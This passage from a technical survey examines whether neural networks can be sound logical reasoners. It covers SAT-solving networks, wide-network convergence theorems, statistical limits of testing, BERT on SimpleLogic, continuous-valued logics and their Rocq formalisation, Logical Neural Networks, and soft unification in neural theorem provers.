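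*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi et al., 2026) combines message passing with newer training methods for networks that apply the same layers many times. After training on medium-sized formulas, a single run of the model solves 1.5 times as many hard formulas as NeuroSAT. One variant keeps a list of the values still possible for each variable, only deletes values from it, and starts again when a variable has none left. This variant can fail by running out of time or by returning a wrong answer. For SAT, wrong answers do little harm, since substituting them into the formula exposes the error. Running out of time leaves it unknown whether the formula is satisfiable, as in the two-variable example.

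### Convergence theorems for wide networks

A real network has millions or billions of parameters, and a point that would be a local minimum with only two parameters usually has a downhill direction when there are a million. Theory supports this objection in one extreme case. As the number of hidden units goes to infinity, a network with suitable random initial weights behaves during training like a linear model, whose squared loss has no bad local minima. Under mild conditions on the data, gradient descent with small steps then fits every training example, so the premise about local minima is false for such networks.

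Fitting the examples is still not soundness, but Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, get from one to the other for certain tasks, among them binary addition and multiplication. Their proof for addition runs roughly as follows:

1. They divide the state of the calculation into small blocks, each holding one pair of digits or one carry, and train on one example for each pattern other than all zeros that a block can contain. Adding 10-bit numbers takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million possible inputs.
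2. They encode these examples as mutually orthogonal vectors, so that different patterns interfere with each other as little as possible.
3. For each output bit, they show that the contribution of the matching examples outweighs the interference from the others. Addition could tolerate up to three interfering examples per bit, and at most one occurs.
4. The average output therefore has the correct sign. Individual networks vary around that average, so they train many of them independently, average the outputs and round after every step.

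With high probability, the rounded result is correct on every input of the given length. The number of networks required grows with the square of the number of bits.

This is an exception to the general argument, but it holds only under restrictive conditions. The network must be infinitely wide, it must be retrained for longer numbers, and someone must prepare a training set that isolates every elementary step of the algorithm. Preparing such a set for a neural reasoner would mean writing out each inference pattern separately, and a person who can do that could write an exact checker instead. A convergence theorem would undermine the general argument only if it covered networks of ordinary size and training data that nobody had designed to spell out the algorithm.

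*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to graph neural networks, again with infinite width, and covers several algorithms, including breadth-first search. Breadth-first search finds paths in a graph, so it can decide entailment for rules with a single atom in the body. Wittig and Vasileiou (2026) write in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* that the assumptions behind an earlier set of guarantees for graph networks limit how far those guarantees apply to standard gradient-based training.

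### What a finite test can establish

Perhaps nobody needs soundness on all inputs, and a very low error rate would be enough. Testing can establish a low error rate, but the number of tests limits how low. A network with error rate p passes 3,000 independent tests without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p = 0.1%. A perfect result on 3,000 tests therefore rules out error rates above roughly 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

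Even a small error rate per step makes errors likely to appear in some long proofs. If each step independently goes wrong with probability 0.001, a 200-step proof has a probability of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of containing at least one error. Without independence, this probability could be lower or slightly higher, but never above 20%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 60,000 single-step tests without a mistake. These numbers assume that the steps come from the same distribution as the tests. That assumption fails if a search program proposes thousands of steps and keeps those that the network accepts, because the network's mistakes will be over-represented among the steps it keeps.

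Error-free runs of that length are rare. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had four tries at each variant and all sixteen answers in a group had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. Independent errors at a rate of 3% would have lowered it to about 61%, so the mistakes cluster on particular questions. The test exaggerates the problem for logic, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and it included only questions that some earlier model had got wrong at least once.

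Generalisation bounds offer a guarantee without a separate test set. One standard bound covers a class of H possible functions. With 95% confidence, every function in the class that makes no mistake on m independent examples has an error rate of at most (ln H + 3)/m. A tiny network with 4,000 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^128,000 functions, so ln H is about 89,000, and certifying an error rate of 0.1% takes about 89 million examples. Sharper bounds exist, but they too limit only the error rate on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

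A bound of this kind would imply soundness only if it fell below the probability of the rarest input. Pan and colleagues note that there are more than 10⁵⁶ different six-variable 3-SAT formulas of the kind they study. If all were equally likely, a network that was wrong about only one would have an error rate below 10⁻⁵⁶, which no feasible amount of data could distinguish from zero.

### SimpleLogic: the right algorithm fits, and training finds another

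Many functions fit any finite training set, and gradient descent is more likely to reach some of them than others, a tendency called implicit bias. The remaining objection is that this bias might favour the function that follows the actual rule, in which case the network would be right on all inputs despite the finite training set.

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested this on SimpleLogic, a set of small Horn problems. Each problem has 5 to 30 atoms, which are adjectives such as "happy" treated as meaningless symbols, and up to four times as many rules, with one to three atoms in each body. The network was BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads the problem and answers in one pass. It had to judge whether a queried atom follows from the facts and rules, which takes up to six rounds of rule application.

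They first built weights for BERT by hand. One layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round of inference, and the result solves every SimpleLogic problem of depth up to 10. The architecture can therefore represent the exact algorithm. They then trained the same architecture on 560,000 sampled problems, with 80,000 examples generated for each depth from 0 to 6. They sampled in two ways. "Rules first" picks facts and rules at random and computes which atoms follow. "Labels first" decides which atoms are to be true and then picks facts and rules that agree. Either method can produce every problem in the set. The test accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

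| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

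The correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on how the problem was sampled, so a network that had learned the algorithm would score the same in every row. Training on both kinds of data removed the gap in scores between them, but a small change to the sampling brought it back.

The network had learned partly statistical patterns. Adding rules to a problem can never invalidate a conclusion, so atoms are more likely to follow in problems with many rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was yes for 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues removed this correlation for problems with up to 80 rules by generating 5.6 million examples and discarding most of them. Accuracy at depth 6 on the labels-first test rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But the number of rules is only one of a great many cues, and the answer can also correlate with combinations of them. Balancing the answers for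 just one combination of three cues would have required at least 55.6 times the original data.

Newer models show similar weaknesses on other problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that written reasoning works on problems close to the training data and breaks under moderate changes of task, length or format. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) took five formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing, and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the order. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five originals unsatisfiable, but was right on only 6.7% of the new versions. These changes cannot affect satisfiability, so the model's correct answers on the originals must have depended on how the formulas were written. Llama 4 showed no such drop, but only because it got all five originals wrong.

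*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of 3-SAT formulas that differ by one small edit, which makes one satisfiable and the other not. Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable, which gives 50% accuracy on such pairs without any reasoning. GPT-5 judged both formulas correctly in 79% of the pairs with 25 variables. With 50 variables this fell to 35%, and only about a fifth of the runs finished in time. More recent models do well on a different test, SAT-Bench. *SAT-RL* (2026) reports scores of 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, went from 14.1% to 97.2% after training with symbolic solvers, although part of that gain came from learning the answer format. It still got about 15 of the 525 problems wrong.

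### Training on every step

BERT was trained only on the final answers in SimpleLogic, whereas Pan and colleagues trained their networks on the complete written search for each formula. They also implemented their hand-constructed transformer and tested it alongside the trained ones. The constructed model made no mistakes on 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas each, with 4 to 20 variables.

The trained models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, learned from 500,000 formulas per training set. On formulas with as many variables as in training, they gave the right verdict 99.1% to 100% of the time, even when the formulas came from a different sampling method. This is much better than BERT's result and suggests that supervising each step helps a great deal. But when Pan and colleagues checked every step of the written search, only 86.1% to 99.4% of the traces followed the procedure throughout. In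 the worst case, a model got 99.8% of the verdicts right but only 86.1% of the traces, so it reached the right verdict through an incorrect search in at least one case out of eight. The models' trouble with larger formulas, mentioned in the previous section, also affected their verdicts.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) provides the best evidence for a helpful implicit bias. It trains a small recurrent network to control a head that reads, writes and moves on an unlimited grid, much like a Turing machine. The network learns to imitate an expert's actions without seeing the expert's internal state. After training on 25 to 75 additions of binary numbers with at most three digits, several controllers added 5,000-digit numbers. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of ones takes 50,070,010 correct actions in a row.

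In experiments by Papazov and colleagues, five out of six configurations of the larger networks reached the test's 5,000-digit limit, although the training data did not force this outcome. Papazov and colleagues constructed an incorrect controller that matches the expert on every addition of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs only 14 internal states, against the expert's 11, and the larger networks were big enough to represent it. Gradient descent was evidently biased toward something close to the true rule. A guarantee would require a proof that this happens in every run, and Papazov and colleagues describe the source and reliability of the bias as an open question.

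In general, more testing can't show that two such controllers agree on every input. No algorithm can take any two of them and compute a length L such that agreement on all inputs up to length L implies agreement on every input, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Papazov and colleagues get their guarantee by extracting discrete controllers from eight trained networks, in some cases by taking the most probable transition in each state, and proving that each controller carries out its target algorithm on inputs of any length. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified the arguments, and a program checks the finitely many transitions. The result applies to the original networks only under further assumptions. One version requires numerical drift in the hidden state to stay below a fixed margin on every input, which the researchers have supported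 with experiments but not proved. Some accurate networks have no correct rule to extract, such as the graph networks described in a later section, for which no rule is sound.

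## Logic with continuous truth values

The loss for the two-variable problem in the previous section used (1 − x)(1 − y) as the degree to which the clause (x or y) failed. That formula comes from product logic, one of several logics whose sentences take values on a continuous scale. These logics define each connective as a function of numbers, so the value of a whole formula is a function of the values of its atoms, and gradient descent can increase it. Researchers hope that a network trained to give a formula a high value will also obey it.

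### From a formula to a loss

Suppose a network N should not change its output much when its input changes slightly. For a fixed input v, the requirement is that |N(x) − N(v)| ≤ δ for every x within distance ε of v. Let δ be 0.10, and suppose that at some x the output moves from 0.50 to 0.65. The atom to evaluate is then 0.15 ≤ 0.10, which is false. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compare several ways of giving such an atom a number:

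- On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), their formula gives 1 − (0.15 − 0.10)/(0.15 + 0.10) = 0.8.
- DL2, which Fischer and colleagues designed in 2019 for training networks on logical constraints, gives −0.05, the size of the violation with a minus sign. Any satisfied inequality gets 0.
- STL takes its name from signal temporal logic, a language for describing how robots and other systems should behave over time. It gives 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. A satisfied inequality gets its margin, so a change of only 0.04 would score 0.06.

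The loss is 1 minus the truth value on the scale from 0 to 1, and the negative of the value on the other two. To handle "for every x", the training program searches for the x within distance ε with the highest loss, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss there, and repeats. With DL2, the gradient becomes zero once the inequality holds, while with STL, training continues to widen the margin.

### The connectives

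Formulas with several atoms also need connectives. In this table, a and b are the values of two subformulas:

| Logic | Scale | a and b | a or b | not a | if a then b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 to 1 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1 | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − a | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| Product | 0 to 1 | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |
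| DL2 | −∞ to 0 | a + b | −ab | none | −max(a − b, 0) |
| STL | −∞ to ∞ | W(a, b) | −W(−a, −b) | −a | none |

W is a weighted average that stays close to the smallest value. For conjuncts a₁, …, aₖ it is

```
m = min(a₁, …, aₖ)        dᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m

if m > 0:   W = Σ aᵢ·e^(−ν·dᵢ) / Σ e^(−ν·dᵢ)
if m < 0:   W = Σ m·e^(dᵢ)·e^(ν·dᵢ) / Σ e^(ν·dᵢ)
if m = 0:   W = 0
```

where ν is a positive constant. As ν grows, W approaches min. Łukasiewicz logic also has a weak "and" and "or", which are min and max; the table shows the strong versions. Logicians usually give Gödel and product logic a stricter negation, which is 1 when a = 0 and 0 otherwise, but 1 − a is common in machine learning. At the values 0 and 1, the three logics on the scale from 0 to 1 all agree with ordinary logic. They differ in between, where a network's outputs usually lie.

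The formula "p or not p" is true in every classical interpretation, but when p = 0.3 it scores 0.7 under max, 0.79 under a + b − ab (the probabilistic sum), and 1 under Łukasiewicz's strong "or". In the first two cases, the shortfall from 1 acts as a loss. Under max, the loss equals p whenever p is below 0.5, so gradient descent moves p from 0.3 down to 0. Training on the formula therefore makes the network treat p as false, even though a valid formula contains no information about p. Łukasiewicz's strong "or" avoids this problem, but it gives "p or p" a value of 0.6, and the matching "and" gives "p and p" a value of 0, although both formulas are classically equivalent to p.

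The logics differ more in long derivations. Suppose a₀ and each of the rules "if a₀ then a₁", "if a₁ then a₂" and so on have values of at least 0.9. In all three logics, the next atom's lowest possible value is the "and" of the lowest possible values of the current atom and the rule. In Gödel logic, this lower bound stays at 0.9 at every step. In product logic, it is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so it is 0.81 after one step and about 0.35 after nine. In Łukasiewicz logic, it falls by 0.1 at each step and reaches 0 after nine.

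If a system accepts conclusions that score at least 0.5, it accepts four steps of this chain under Łukasiewicz logic, five under product logic, and any number under Gödel logic. The premises classically entail every atom in the chain, so the system is incomplete under the first two logics. Under Gödel logic it accepts every atom, but a conclusion that depends on a thousand doubtful rules scores as high as one that depends on a single doubtful rule. Łukasiewicz logic adds up the imperfections of the premises, as the PAC guarantee described earlier does. Its result is the safe one if the scores are read as probabilities.

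### Why no conjunction has every useful property

Using min for conjunction has a serious drawback in training. If three conjuncts have the values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the derivative of their minimum is 1 with respect to the lowest and 0 with respect to the others, so training improves only the lowest. If all three are at 0.5, raising just one leaves the minimum at 0.5. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem and designed an STL conjunction to avoid it. Neural theorem provers, the subject of the next section, also combine scores with min and max.

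Three properties are at stake:

- Idempotence: the conjunction of several copies of a value is that value, so "p and p" scores the same as p.
- Associativity: the grouping does not matter, so "(p and q) and r" scores the same as "p and (q and r)".
- Shadow-lifting: when all conjuncts have the same non-zero value, the partial derivative of the conjunction with respect to each of them is positive. Raising any one conjunct slightly then raises the whole.

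No conjunction has all three. The argument takes only a few lines if the conjunction is also smooth and ignores the order of its conjuncts:

1. By associativity and idempotence, repeated values merge. The conjunctions of {1, 1, 1 + ε} and of {1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε} therefore both equal the conjunction of {1, 1 + ε}.
2. By idempotence, raising all three conjuncts from 1 to 1 + ε raises the conjunction by ε. Since order doesn't matter, each conjunct contributes a third of that, so each partial derivative at (1, 1, 1) is 1/3.
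3. For small ε, the conjunction of {1, 1, 1 + ε} is then about 1 + ε/3 and that of {1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε} is about 1 + 2ε/3. Step 1 says they are equal, which is a contradiction.

Each conjunction in the table lacks at least one of these properties. Min lacks shadow-lifting, and STL's conjunction lacks associativity. Product logic and DL2 lack idempotence, so writing the same constraint twice changes the loss but not the formula's meaning. Łukasiewicz's strong "and" has only associativity, because it equals 0 whenever a + b is below 1.

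Shadow-lifting guarantees a positive derivative, but the derivative can still be too small to be useful. In product logic, the derivative with respect to one conjunct is the product of all the others, so with twenty conjuncts at 0.5 it is only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Taking the logarithm avoids this problem by turning the product into a sum, which has the same form as DL2's conjunction.

The STL conjunction can fall when one of its conjuncts rises. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that this happens with any conjunction that has shadow-lifting and their other five desired properties. With ν = 3 and one conjunct fixed at −1, raising the other from −1 to −0.6 lifts the conjunction from −1 to about −0.92. Raising that conjunct further to 0, where it is satisfied, lowers the conjunction to −0.97. So while one constraint is badly violated, the gradient can push another away from being satisfied.

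Their experiment shows a similar trade-off. A simulated robot had to keep visiting two regions, and the learning program ran 25 times with each conjunction. The new conjunction satisfied the task 20% to 25% faster than min. But without initial guidance towards a solution, the program found a feasible one in only 60% of runs with the new conjunction, against 84% with min. With even weak guidance, both always succeeded.

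### What the Rocq proofs establish

Affeldt and colleagues checked properties of these logics in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, in about 9,400 lines of code. The 2026 version extends Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*. Together, the two versions give this picture:

| Logic | Idempotent "and" | Associative "and" | Shadow-lifting | Adequate to Boolean logic | Sound calculus |
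|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | without negation | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes | without negation | none known |

A logic is adequate to Boolean logic if every formula that scores as true or false has that same truth value in Boolean logic. The 2024 version calls this property soundness. The 2026 version changes some connectives and leaves adequacy for the revised logics to future work.

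Łukasiewicz logic can rate a false formula as fully true because partial truths add up. On the scale from 0 to 1, the equation 1 = 2 has the value 2/3. Under the strong "or", the formula "1 = 2 or 1 = 2" therefore has the value min(1, 4/3) = 1, so its loss is zero even though it is false. In STL, negation can make a false formula count as true. For example, 3 = 3 scores 0, which has to count as true, but its negation scores −0, which is also 0. Excluding 0 from the scale would fix this but would create a point where the function has no derivative, so Affeldt and colleagues left negation out of the theorem.

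Adequacy also applies only to values at which a logic counts a formula as fully true or fully false. The inequality 0.15 ≤ 0.10 received a score of 0.8 in the example above, and no theorem establishes what that score means.

The formalisation exposed errors in earlier pen-and-paper work. An earlier paper with some of the same authors had wrongly argued, by analogy with other logics, that Yager logic, a family that includes Łukasiewicz logic as a special case, was adequate. It had also scaled comparisons such as ≤ incorrectly. Nobody had proved that the values stayed between 0 and 1, because it seemed obvious. Even simple functions led to mistakes, which suggests some caution about unchecked proofs for more complicated differentiable systems. For the STL conjunction, Varnai and Dimarogonas had written out the proof of shadow-lifting only for negative values, noting that the positive case follows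 the same pattern. Affeldt and colleagues proved both cases formally, but first had to add L'Hôpital's rule to Rocq's mathematical library.

The last column of the table concerns a calculus, a set of inference rules for deriving formulas from one another. The 2026 version proves that such rules are sound for Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic, and introduces a new sound calculus for DL2. For STL, a calculus of the usual kind is unlikely, according to the 2026 version, because the conjunction is not associative. It gives one only for the limit in which W becomes min, again without negation. It does not prove that the new calculi are complete.

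### Sound rules, classical validity and trained networks

In a sound calculus for a many-valued logic, if the rules derive q from p, then the value of q is at least the value of p, whatever values the atoms have. Classical interpretations are the special case in which every atom is 0 or 1, so whatever the rules derive in Gödel, Łukasiewicz or product logic is also classically valid. These calculi are incomplete for classical logic, however, because the inequality must also hold at intermediate values, where some classically valid formulas fall below 1. In Gödel logic with the stricter negation, "p or not p" has value 0.3 when p = 0.3. In Łukasiewicz and product logic, "if p then (p and p)" has value 0.5 when p = 0.5.

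The four contradictory clauses from the previous section, (x or y), (not x or y), (x or not y) and (not x or not y), show how large the gap can be. At x = y = 0.5, Łukasiewicz's strong "or" gives every clause the value 1. A network that outputs 0.5 for both atoms therefore has zero loss, but rounding its outputs in any direction violates one of the clauses. At the same point, max would give each clause 0.5 and product logic would give each 0.75, so the loss would be above zero, which would indicate a problem.

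Neither adequacy nor a sound calculus implies that a trained network satisfies the formula. If the requirement on N(x) has an STL value of at least 0, the inequality holds at that x. The requirement covers every x within distance ε, but training evaluates the formula only at points found by a search, which can end at a local optimum. Training also usually stops with some loss remaining. The Rocq development contains no proof about any network's behaviour. Affeldt and colleagues present the logics as a way to train a network towards a property that a separate verifier must then check.

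Logic Tensor Networks, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, illustrate the problem with loss that remains after training. They represent each object as a vector, use a neural network to compute how true each atom is, and train the network to satisfy a set of formulas under one of the logics above. In one experiment with eight people, the formulas included the rule that friends of smokers smoke, which is false in classical logic if even one smoker has a non-smoking friend. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020) report in *Logical Neural Networks* that the trained network satisfied this rule to degree 0.96 although the data contained evidence against it.

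### Logical Neural Networks

In Riegel and colleagues' more careful design, the network has one neuron for each atom and each connective in a set of formulas. Every neuron stores a lower and an upper bound on its truth value instead of a single number. Bounds of [1, 1] mean true, [0, 0] false and [0, 1] unknown. If a neuron's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the formulas and facts contradict each other.

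Inference alternates between two passes. The upward pass computes bounds for each formula from the bounds of its parts. The downward pass computes bounds for a part from the bounds of the whole formula and its other parts. For example, it computes bounds on q from bounds on "if p then q" and on p. With Łukasiewicz connectives and lower bounds of 0.9 on both, q gets a lower bound of 0.8, as in the chain above. Bounds can only tighten, and Riegel and colleagues prove that for propositional formulas the process comes within any chosen distance of its limit in finite time.

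From the family knowledge base, such a network derives bounds of [1, 1] for grandfather(abe, bart). It leaves parent(abe, homer) at [0, 1], which is correct because the premises entail neither that atom nor its negation.

The connectives have adjustable weights, so gradient descent can train the network. The correctness proof for CILP, the translation of logic programs described earlier, covered only the weights before training. Riegel and colleagues constrain the weights or the activation functions so that every "and" and "or" still behaves classically on classical inputs after training. This guarantee applies to the trained network, but it is limited because training may also loosen the bounds on the facts and rules themselves. In the experiment with smokers, training removed every contradiction by loosening bounds, and left the rule about friends with bounds of about [0.65, 1]. The conclusions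 then follow from the loosened premises, which may differ from the ones a person wrote down.

On a benchmark of university data with 102,707 facts, the network answered all 14 queries with no wrong or missing answers. Two of the three symbolic systems tested missed more than a fifth of the answers on average. The network also proved all 25 problems that Riegel and colleagues selected from 937 in a library for theorem provers. They had excluded every problem with functions or equality, so the result provides little evidence about harder proofs.

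Propagating bounds is incomplete in general. For example, if the clauses (x or y), (not x or y) and (x or not y) all have bounds [1, 1], and x and y start at [0, 1], no bound ever tightens, because either part of each clause could make it true. Riegel and colleagues also describe a variant whose bounds limit the probability that a formula is true, and prove that these bounds are always correct. In this example, the variant returns [0, 1] for "x and y", although the probability of that formula must be 1.

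### A complete system for truth values

Completeness theorems for many-valued logics usually cover only formulas with the value 1. *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (Fagin, Riegel and Gray, 2020) removes this limitation. It uses sentences of the form (σ₁, …, σₖ, S), where the σᵢ are formulas and S is a set of k-tuples of numbers. Such a sentence means that the values of σ₁, …, σₖ form a tuple in S.

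Tuples are necessary because separate ranges lose information. In Gödel logic, if "p or q" has the value 0.5, then p and q both lie between 0 and 0.5. But those ranges also allow p = q = 0.3, which would give "p or q" the value 0.3. The set S can rule this out by requiring at least one of the two values to be exactly 0.5.

The system has one axiom, which says that every value lies between 0 and 1, and six inference rules. Five of them reorder the formulas in a sentence, add new ones, intersect two sets of tuples, drop formulas, or enlarge a set. The remaining rule deletes every tuple that disagrees with the definition of a connective. In Łukasiewicz logic, modus ponens looks like this:

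```
1. (p, {0.9})                                   premise
2. (if p then q, {0.9})                         premise
3. (p, if p then q, q, {0.9} × {0.9} × [0,1])   add formulas, reorder, intersect
4. (p, if p then q, q, {(0.9, 0.9, 0.8)})       delete tuples that break the connective
5. (q, {0.8})                                   drop the other formulas
```

With the product logic's definition of "if", the same derivation gives 0.81. In Gödel logic the rule can never have exactly the value 0.9 when p does, so the premises have to be given values of "at least 0.9", and the derivation then gives q a value of at least 0.9. Fagin and colleagues prove that the system is sound and complete for propositional logic with any such connectives, so it derives every sentence that follows from a finite set of others. Badia, Fagin and Noguera (2022), in *New foundations of reasoning via real-valued first-order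 logics*, prove corresponding completeness theorems for first-order logics. Because S can be any set of tuples, checking a step may require comparing infinite sets. Fagin and colleagues give a decision procedure for Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic that uses linear programming and works under certain assumptions.

This is the strongest result in favour of continuous truth values, because it shows that reasoning about them can be as exact as classical logic. On the three clauses, for example, the complete system derives that x and y are equal and lie between 0.5 and 1, whereas the bounds in the Logical Neural Network never change. The complete system cannot derive that x and y are true, because that doesn't follow in Łukasiewicz logic.

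One can recover the classical answer by adding the premises (x, {0, 1}) and (y, {0, 1}), which restrict each atom to fully false or fully true. The system then derives x = 1 and y = 1, and in general it derives exactly the classical consequences. But these premises exclude the values between 0 and 1, which gradient descent has to pass through.

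## Neural theorem provers and approximate matching of symbols

The logics of the previous section let atoms be partly true but keep symbols distinct. Neural theorem provers instead relax the test of whether two symbols are the same. On the family knowledge base, Prolog fails on the query grandpa(abe, bart) because no fact or rule mentions grandpa. Rocktäschel and Riedel wanted a prover that could still use the grandfather rule, because "grandpa" and "grandfather" mean nearly the same thing. They replaced the identity test with soft unification, which matches two symbols by the similarity of their vectors.

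Exact backward chaining, formalized as SLD-resolution, is both sound and complete. *FÆRDXEL* (2024), which describes an expert system for Danish traffic law, restates the classical result that every answer a finished derivation computes follows from the program (soundness), and that every answer that follows from the program is an instance of one that some derivation computes (completeness). A neural theorem prover keeps the structure of this procedure but matches symbols approximately, so one can ask which of the two properties survives.

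### How the prover scores a proof

The prover carries a proof state, which consists of the current substitution and a score between 0 and 1. It starts with an empty substitution and a score of 1, and builds a network from these parts:

- **unify** compares a goal with a fact or rule head, position by position. A variable gets bound to whatever stands opposite it, and the score stays the same. For two constants or two predicates x and y, unify computes s(x, y) = exp(−D), where D is the distance between their vectors, and lowers the score to s(x, y) if that is smaller.
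- **or** and **and** call each other as in ordinary backward chaining, and "or" returns a separate proof state for every fact and rule head that it tries.
- The score of the query is the maximum over all finished proofs. The score of one proof is the minimum of its similarities, as in Gödel logic.

Unification fails outright only when the two atoms have different numbers of arguments. To keep the network finite, the prover also stops at a maximum depth and applies each rule containing variables at most once per proof.

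With depth 2, a query with two constants has nine branches in the family knowledge base. Three of them fail because they would use the grandfather rule twice, and the other six all count as proofs. The table follows the branch that uses the facts in the usual order, with a similarity of 0.9 between grandpa and grandfather and 0.4 between abe and bart:

| Comparison | grandpa(abe, bart) | grandpa(bart, abe) |
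|---|---|---|
| Query predicate with grandfather | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First argument with abe, in father(abe, homer) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second argument with bart, in parent(homer, bart) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Score of the proof | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The query grandpa(abe, bart) scores 0.9, provided neither fact resembles it more closely. This is the behaviour Rocktäschel and Riedel wanted. But the false query grandpa(bart, abe) scores 0.4, and the other five branches don't change that, since each of them also compares abe with bart somewhere. Prolog would abandon all of these branches at the first mismatch. Here a mismatch only lowers the score, and since exp(−D) is never 0, every two-place atom gets a positive score.

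An exact match always scores 1, because a symbol is at distance 0 from itself. Any conclusion with an exact proof within the prover's limits therefore scores 1, however training changes the vectors, so approximate matching can add conclusions but never remove them. If we accept only scores of 1 and all the vectors differ, the prover is sound on this knowledge base, but it then behaves like ordinary backward chaining and the vectors don't affect its conclusions. With any lower threshold, soundness depends on the distances between the vectors.

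Many of the inferences people want from similarity hold in only one direction, but similarity is symmetric, so these inferences need a rule instead. Suppose father and parent have a similarity of 0.8. If the knowledge base contains father(abe, homer), the prover gives parent(abe, homer) a score of 0.8, which seems reasonable, since fathers are parents. But if it contains parent(marge, bart), the prover also gives father(marge, bart) a score of at least 0.8, even though Marge is Bart's mother.

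### How training moves a score across a threshold

Training hides one known fact at a time and asks the prover to derive it from the rest. Without the hiding, every fact would match itself with a score of 1 and nothing would be learned. Corrupted facts, as before, serve as negative examples, and the program uses only those that are not already listed. The loss is

```
− Σ ln score(known fact, hidden)  −  Σ ln(1 − score(corrupted fact))
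```

Suppose the knowledge base also states that Abe and Bart both live in Springfield. When the program hides lives_in(bart, springfield), the best remaining proof matches it with lives_in(abe, springfield) and scores 0.4. Because the similarity is exp(−D), the loss for this fact is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, which is the distance between the two vectors. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 moves each vector 0.05 towards the other, so the similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.44, 0.49 and 0.54 in three steps, and reaches 0.89 after eight. The score of grandpa(bart, abe) rises with it. A system that accepts scores above 0.5 would reject Bart as Abe's grandfather before training but accept him after three steps, because the two live in the same town.

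Corrupted facts push the other way. Replacing abe with bart in father(abe, homer) gives father(bart, homer), which also scores 0.4 and has a target of 0. If known facts pull the two vectors together k times as often as corrupted facts push them apart, the loss is smallest when

```
k = s/(1 − s),   that is,   s = k/(k + 1)
```

The similarity settles at 0.5 with k = 1 and at 0.9 with k = 9. For any threshold below 1, some mix of training facts therefore gives the false grandfather(bart, abe) a score above the threshold. The loss rewards scores that separate listed facts from random ones and has no term for entailment, and two people who share many facts end up close together.

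The prover can also learn rules. A user supplies a template such as "r(X, Y) if p(X, Z) and q(Z, Y)", in which r, p and q are vectors without names, and gradient descent adjusts these along with all the other vectors. After training, replacing each of these vectors with the nearest known predicate gives a readable rule. The rule's confidence is the lowest similarity between a vector and the predicate that replaces it, and no proof that uses the rule can score higher. On a task about the location of countries, the prover learned that a country lies in the region of its neighbours' neighbours, with a confidence of 0.32. The readable rule approximates the vectors the prover uses, and a later section discusses whether such a rule faithfully describes the network.

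### Programs that entail the same atoms but score differently

A score with a clear meaning should at least depend only on what the premises entail. Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, found that the scores of neural theorem provers can depend on how someone wrote the premises down. Their counterexample uses these two programs:

```
Both programs:   p(a)  p(b)  p(c)
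Program 1 adds:  eq(X, X) if p(X)
Program 2 adds:  eq(a, a)  eq(b, b)  eq(c, c)
```

Programs 1 and 2 entail the same variable-free atoms, so they are logically equivalent in Maene and De Raedt's sense. Suppose s(a, b) = 0.5 and s(a, c) = s(b, c) = 0.7, and the query is eq(a, b), which neither program entails. In program 1, matching the query with eq(X, X) binds X to a, and b then has to match a, so the score is 0.5. In program 2, the query can also match eq(c, c), which compares a with c and b with c. This proof scores min(0.7, 0.7) = 0.7, the maximum over the proofs. A system with a threshold of 0.6 would therefore reject eq(a, b) in program 1 and accept it in program 2.

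The similarities in this example correspond to distances of about 0.69, 0.36 and 0.36, which three points in a plane can easily have.

### Similarity as a set of extra premises

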